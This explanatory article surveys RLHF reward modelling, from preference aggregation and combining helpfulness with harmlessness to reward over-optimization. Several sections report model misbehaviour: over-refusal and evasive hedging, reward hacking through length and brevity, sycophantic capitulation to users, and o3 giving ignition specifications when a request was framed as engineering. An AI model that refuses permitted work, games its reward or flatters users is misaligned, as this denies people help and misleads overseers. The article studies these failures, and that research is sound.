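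$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

with $\beta$ = 0.02 and $\gamma$ = 27.8. The last term is the pretraining objective from the first section, and the reference model is the fine-tuned model from which PPO started.

The extra term made the performance drops smaller on every affected benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labelers' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ instead of adding the term lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customer prompts, while the drops occurred on other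 kinds of text.

### What InstructGPT gained

In the main test, labelers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Customers had written these prompts for instruction-following models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

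Training on instructions alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks written as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that such collections are weighted toward tasks with easily checked answers, like classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

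The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. When a task called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 according to the paper's introduction, but the results section calls the improvement small. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which had won on preference, scored slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

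InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect this came from telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, it has to learn from examples when humility is good and when it is evasive.

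### Do people's reasons fit on one scale?

Bradley–Terry assumes that everyone's choices come from the same scores plus some randomness. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which could happen if every pair of answers split them 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. An even division might mean that labelers were indifferent, or that two groups had strong and opposite preferences, but in both cases the loss is lowest when the two answers get the same score.

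Some of the disagreement is noise. In the summarization project, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in training. If each group had its own standard of quality, the drop should have been larger. But all the groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so this shows only that one scale works for a fairly uniform group of labelers.

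Other disagreements are about what matters in a summary. Stiennon and colleagues illustrate this with a post by a bride-to-be anxious about dress shopping without her mother. One summary captured her general worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. With more labels, researchers could measure that split more precisely, but that wouldn't settle whether capturing the gist should count for more than accuracy.

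### Whose preferences the average represents

Suppose 100 labelers rank three dinner suggestions. Sixty eat meat and rank beef stew first, vegetable curry second and plain rice last. Forty are vegetarians and rank curry first, rice second and stew last. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers but not the labelers' diets, so diet is a hidden context.

Stew beats each alternative by 60 to 40. But if the Bradley–Terry loss is minimized over all three pairs, curry gets the highest score, 0.31 above stew. The fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer stew to curry, when 60% do. At the minimum, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

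$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of labelers who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. Curry wins 140 of its 200 comparisons, stew 120 and rice 40. Ranking options by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, one of many studied in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Take rice off the list and stew leads curry by 0.41. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which others the labelers happened to see. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts and won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but its loss contains the same voting rule.

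Curry may well be the better recommendation, since nobody ranks it last. But no one chose the voting rule for that reason, and reinforcement learning exaggerates its result. Under the exact solution from the first section, with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a lead of 0.31 multiplies curry's odds against stew by about 4 million. Real training stops well short of that solution but pushes in the same direction, so comparisons from a divided group of labelers can produce a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

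Labelers also lack context about the user. They didn't write the prompts, and they couldn't see where an answer would be used, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. They also weren't a cross-section of the public. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%, and about three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions. The prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

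Ouyang and colleagues reply that they aimed to show the method can fit a particular group, and they don't claim that theirs was the right one. They also report that a separate set of labelers, who produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. The separate labelers hadn't taken the screening test, so they are a somewhat better check than the five-group experiment, but they came from the same two companies.

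The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people an answer affects, or training models that can follow the preferences of different groups. Either approach would require knowing who made each judgment, and someone would still have to decide which group's preferences count in a given case. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with an answer instead of picking the best one. Two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both faults are real. Developers later moved in this direction by scoring qualities separately, starting with helpfulness and harmlessness.

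Human comparisons are also slow to collect. The summarization training set alone took thousands of labeler hours. By 2026, developers can use programs to check mathematics and code, and language models to judge many open-ended answers. Human comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone, which have no correct answer to check, and for testing whether a model grader agrees with people. The Bradley–Terry loss was first used with human comparisons but is now used more widely. It works the same way when a language model makes the choices, and DPO uses it to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

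## Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately (2022–2025)

InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers on overall quality, whereas Anthropic collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers built two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, they asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful one.

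The two sets conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. If someone wants help planning a bank robbery, for example, the most helpful reply is usually also the most harmful.

Chat models trained only for helpfulness had the same problem and were far easier to red-team. Early models trained on both sets had the opposite fault, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognizing a harmful request and is easier to learn than giving a useful answer.

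Workers picked the more harmful reply at each step, which made the model's evasiveness worse. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a model that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, and they called this a "hostage negotiator". They reduced the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The later models were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only for helpfulness, though some evasiveness remained.

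### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine two criteria is to add them with weights. Bai, Jones and colleagues tried this on the reward model's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so at applying the right standard to each. Distinguishing requests this way still leaves open what to do when an answer is both useful and risky.

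Suppose graders score two answers from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and answer B gets 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.75, so B wins. If helpfulness counts three times as much as safety, A wins by 0.725 to 0.675. A wins only when helpfulness has more than 70% of the weight, and a developer can't determine from the scores alone whether to set the weight above or below that.

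DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used a sum to train Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body. They showed each rater one rule, asked the rater to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then asked whether it had. From these judgments they trained a model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had followed a given rule. They trained other reward models on ordinary preferences between replies. The reward for a reply of $T$ tokens was

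$$R = \tilde R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde R_{\text{rule}_i} - \big(\beta T + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}[\text{invalid}]\big),$$

where a tilde marks a score rescaled to a common range, $n$ is the number of rules, and the last part penalizes length and bad formatting.

When the preference and rule scores are summed, a high enough preference score can make up for a broken rule. Training on preferences alone made people prefer Sparrow's replies much more often, but it also made the model break more rules. Including the rule scores in training reduced violations, as did adding red-teaming questions to the training prompts, and doing both reduced them most. In the final tests, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

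Training didn't help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters' well-being. They also note that many of the people choosing between replies had never worked on the rules and may have picked replies that broke them. If so, the preference score rewarded some of the behavior that the rule score penalized.

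To choose among several sampled replies when Sparrow was in use, DeepMind multiplied the scores instead of adding them:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}}\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. If Sparrow's reply is certain to break one rule, the whole score is zero. Otherwise, having many rules softens the penalty for probably breaking one. With 23 rules, a reply that has a 1% chance of following one rule and is sure to follow the rest loses only 18% of its score.

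### Changing what counts as harmless

Anthropic's next method kept a single reward model for both criteria but replaced the harmlessness labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles in plain English and had language models apply them. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training had four steps:

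1. A helpful-only model answers red-teaming prompts, criticizes each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
3. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to red-teaming prompts, and another language model picks the less harmful answer according to a principle.
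4. Anthropic mixes these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trains one reward model on the mixture, and runs reinforcement learning.

The harmlessness labels are probabilities instead of choices. If the judge gives answer 1 a probability $p$ of being less harmful, and $\Delta$ is answer 1's reward minus answer 2's, the loss is

$$L = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

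As with human choices, the gap between the two scores settles at the log odds, so the judge's confidence determines how much higher the safer answer scores. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the chat model learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. A 99% label produces a gap of 4.6 and a 60% label a gap of 0.4, so the limit in effect gave harmlessness less weight.

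The resulting model was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it significantly more harmless than the models trained on human harmlessness labels. With too much training, it became overly harsh or gave stock reassurance. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

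It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using a model as the judge. The older human labels probably rewarded evasion, because Anthropic had asked workers only about harm. For the new evaluation, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older models were therefore tested on a different definition of harmlessness from the one they had learned. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap.

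### A gate between two reward models

Meta used separate helpfulness and safety reward models to train its Llama 2 chat models, reasoning that one model would struggle to learn both when to help and when to refuse. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that separation mattered more for helpfulness. The helpfulness model picked the better answer in 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model did so in 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model picked the better answer 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

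Meta didn't add the two scores. It used one or the other:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safe}} < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score alone, so answer B beats answer A by 0.9 to 0.2. On an untagged prompt, A's safety score of 0.2 is just above the threshold, so the reward is the helpfulness score and A wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If A's safety score fell to 0.14, below the threshold, its reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.14.

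On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the tags had to catch much of the rest.

Since helpfulness doesn't count on tagged prompts, a bare refusal can get the same reward as a thoughtful one if the safety model scores them equally. Meta found that false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns, became more common as it added safety data. They were still rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The average helpfulness score didn't change as Meta added safety data, so a developer tracking only that average would have missed the increase in false refusals.

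Over several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, the number of prompts each expert wrote per hour that drew a violation from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The drop reflects all of Meta's safety work, including extra fine-tuning data, not just the gate.

### A limit with an adjustable price

*Safe RLHF* (2023) treats harmlessness as a limit to satisfy instead of a quality to maximize. Alongside a reward model $r$ for helpfulness, it uses a cost model $c$ for harm and, in the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), solves

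$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack because only the gaps between them matter. Labelers therefore compare two answers for harm and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss as

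$$L = -\log\sigma\big(c(y_w)-c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w c(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l c(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term orders the answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

To enforce the limit, training maximizes $r - \lambda(c - d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of harm. The algorithm alternates between updating the chat model and updating the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a follow-up for models that also handle images, gives the price update as

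$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is the recent average cost measured from the limit. The price rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, which keeps a high price from making the updates larger. At any one moment, then, the rule is a weighted average of helpfulness and harm, with weights that training adjusts.

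In the worked example, suppose an answer's cost is 1 minus its safety score, so A has a cost of 0.8 and B has a cost of 0.1, and suppose the limit is 0.2. When the weight on cost is very low, A scores higher overall and the model goes over the limit. The weight then rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, where A and B score the same. If these were the only possible answers, the best policy within the limit would still give A one time in seven, because the limit applies to the average cost. Across many prompts, a model could stay within the limit by being very safe on most of them and unsafe where an unsafe answer adds the most helpfulness.

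According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), two later methods change how cost is constrained. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, gave less harmful answers to red-teaming prompts after Safe RLHF. A learned cost model scored the harmfulness, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

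### Products and logarithms

Under a weighted sum, an extra point of helpfulness is worth the same whether an answer is safe or dangerous. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding:

$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is an answer's Bradley–Terry score on criterion $i$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score. The sigmoid turns the difference between them into the probability that people would prefer the answer to one with the reference score, which serves as the probability that the answer is "good" on that criterion. If the criteria are independent, $R$ is the log of the probability that the answer is good on all of them, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

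The transform also gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 3 below the reference to 2 below adds 0.92 to the reward, but raising it from 3 above to 4 above adds only 0.03. Anthropic's evasive models had made already harmless answers even more harmless, which would gain a model little under this transform. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements over untransformed rewards when they trained models to be both helpful and harmless.

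The rules differ in which answer they favor and how strongly. The last column of this table shows how much each rule multiplies B's odds against A, using the formula for the best policy from the first section with $\beta$ = 0.25. The calculation treats the scores as probabilities and leaves out the rescaling that Meta applied after its gate.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Multiplies B's odds by |
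|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| Average, helpfulness weighted 3 to 1 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| Gate, tagged prompt | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16 |
| Gate, untagged prompt | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.54 | 4.2 |
| Log of the product | −1.71 | −0.62 | 81 |

A product and its logarithm always rank answers the same way, but the logarithm widens the gap between answers much more when one has a score near zero. If A's safety score fell from 0.2 to 0.01, B's lead would grow from 0.36 to 0.53 under the product and from 1.1 to 4.1 under the logarithm. As A's safety score approached zero, B's lead under the logarithm would grow without limit.

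### Scoring the refusal or scoring the answer

Any of these rules can still produce a model that refuses too much, depending on what the safety grader measures. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, an early method similar to rubric grading, score the form of a refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives a simplified example in which the model should refuse the request outright. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7 points. Each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by a point, and a reply with disallowed content gets 1. The researchers use rankings like these to fit a safety reward based on features of the reply, then combine that reward with the score from a helpful-only reward model. This scoring can discourage lecturing, but a refusal still ranks highest for this kind of request.

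That is a problem for dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse. One prompt, phrased like an engineering exercise, asked for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a material common in fireworks, and o3 gave them in full. It refused a second prompt that asked for the same information but opened by asking how to light the material at a distance.

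All-or-nothing scoring encourages a model to switch from a full answer to a refusal after a small change in a prompt's wording. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for the right choice between complying and refusing and 0 for the wrong one, and the wording suggests a probability $q$ that refusing is right. Complying then earns $1-q$ on average and refusing earns $q$, so the best choice changes from complying to refusing when $q$ rises above 0.5.

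OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, scores the content of the answer. A safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline answers in between. A helpfulness score $h$ gives credit for doing what the user asked, or for explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Here is how the two approaches would score four replies to a dual-use question, using invented values for $h$ and $s$.

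| Reply | Helpful | Safe | Product | If the right choice is to comply | If the right choice is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the overview never wins, because it ties with full instructions in one case and fails in the other. Under the product, the overview wins regardless of the user's apparent intent. But the product gives full instructions and a bare refusal the same reward, even though the instructions could cause harm and the refusal is merely useless. Giving credit for alternatives helps by giving a good refusal a higher reward than either.

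OpenAI also changed the written policy behind the safety score. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. Intent still matters when it is clear. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to provide even information it could otherwise give.

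OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test than comparing GPT-5 with o3 by training two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They graded answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a slight decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other model's. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives scores up to 3.

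Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The newer models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but unsafe answers also became milder in the controlled pair.

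These results support scoring the content of answers, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores is better than adding them. The controlled experiment changed both the reward and the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI didn't report a version that kept the new examples but added the scores. Other researchers have borrowed the more helpful style of refusal without changing when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model toward explaining why it is refusing and suggesting alternatives.

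## What happens when a learned score is pushed too far (2022–2024)

The rules in the previous section combine scores as if each one were correct. But a reward model's scores are estimates, most accurate on answers like the ones labelers compared, and training moves the policy toward answers unlike those. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

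### Why high scores contain errors

Suppose a completion's score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of a completion with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, a completion that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Choosing the highest-scoring completion selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it rewards an overrated completion as much as a good one with the same score.

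Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it can't explain why answers get worse, since expected quality still rises with the score. The decline must have another cause, most likely that errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In one of their examples, if longer answers were better in every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, because the data contain no answers that were too long.

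The paper also gives an example of best-of-n sampling on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of $n$. A much larger "gold" reward model then scored that answer, and its score stood in for true quality.

| Samples | Answer picked | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
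| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model scored the right answer highest among 10 samples, but larger samples included wrong answers that it scored higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

### The two curves

A single question is too noisy to show a trend, and paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n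 and PPO, and tracked the gold score. For most PPO runs, they turned off the KL penalty.

They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the starting policy's score set to zero, these curves fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

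The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In both curves, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly over-optimization reduces that gain. The reinforcement learning curve does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

The gain peaks at a distance of $d = a/2b$ (a caption in the paper mislabels this as the maximum score) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples, and the compute required is enough to keep most users of best-of-n from getting that far.

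The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives a peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a gain of $b\,d^*$. Going further takes much less computation here, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimize, so a KL value that is safe for one method is not a reliable guide for the other.

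Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then checked it on up to 60,000, and it held. They also varied the models and the data:

- As the proxy grew, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, so larger reward models withstood more optimization.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on 2,000 comparisons hardly helped, while 8,000 different ones did.
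- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

The experiment leaves out the errors people make when they sometimes choose answers that only look good. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so no curve fitted to a gold model can include those errors.

A study from 2026 filled in the part about data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the gold rewards of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, no method can gain more than

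$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reproduces the early square-root growth in the older curves. The second means that beyond a certain KL, more optimization can't help without more comparisons. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

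They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fit about as well. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their result doesn't show what more comparisons per prompt would do. They also selected or reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy.

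### Longer answers

Chat models trained on preferences write longer answers, and researchers long treated this as a minor side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD).

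| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

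WebGPT's labelers preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the model's answers more than doubled in length. Some of this amplification happened in the reward model. It gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores, and where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when that ranking was wrong.

Optimization added the rest. Let $A$ be any trait of a completion, such as its length. For the best policy from the first section, with KL coefficient $\beta$, differentiating the average of $A$ gives

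$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(A, r).$$

As the penalty weakens, the average length keeps rising as long as longer completions tend to score higher, even slightly. Labelers' choices influence whether they do, and the developer decides how much to weaken the penalty.

In the last row of the table, a reward for length alone, up to a target, did as well as the learned reward. This result is harder to interpret than the others because language models judged the comparisons, and they may favor length themselves. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers barely helped or did worse than chance, so length can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from adding words in easy ways, such as repetition, so it added detail instead.

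Averaging the loss within each completion, as described in the first section, can lengthen wrong answers even when the reward has no length bias. Developers now often add a reward for brevity, but training can push that reward too far as well. In an example from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model trained only for correctness solved a remainder problem in 205 tokens, while the same model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity rewards gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens.

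### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

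To find out whether labelers preferred answers that agreed with the user, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. They then fitted a model to predict the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labelers also favored truthful answers, all else equal.

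A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, so some probably chose the false answer because it convinced them, not to reward flattery.

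Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-n made a helpful-only model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Both results are consistent with the covariance formula, which depends on the answers the current policy writes and their scores, both of which differed between the two experiments. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

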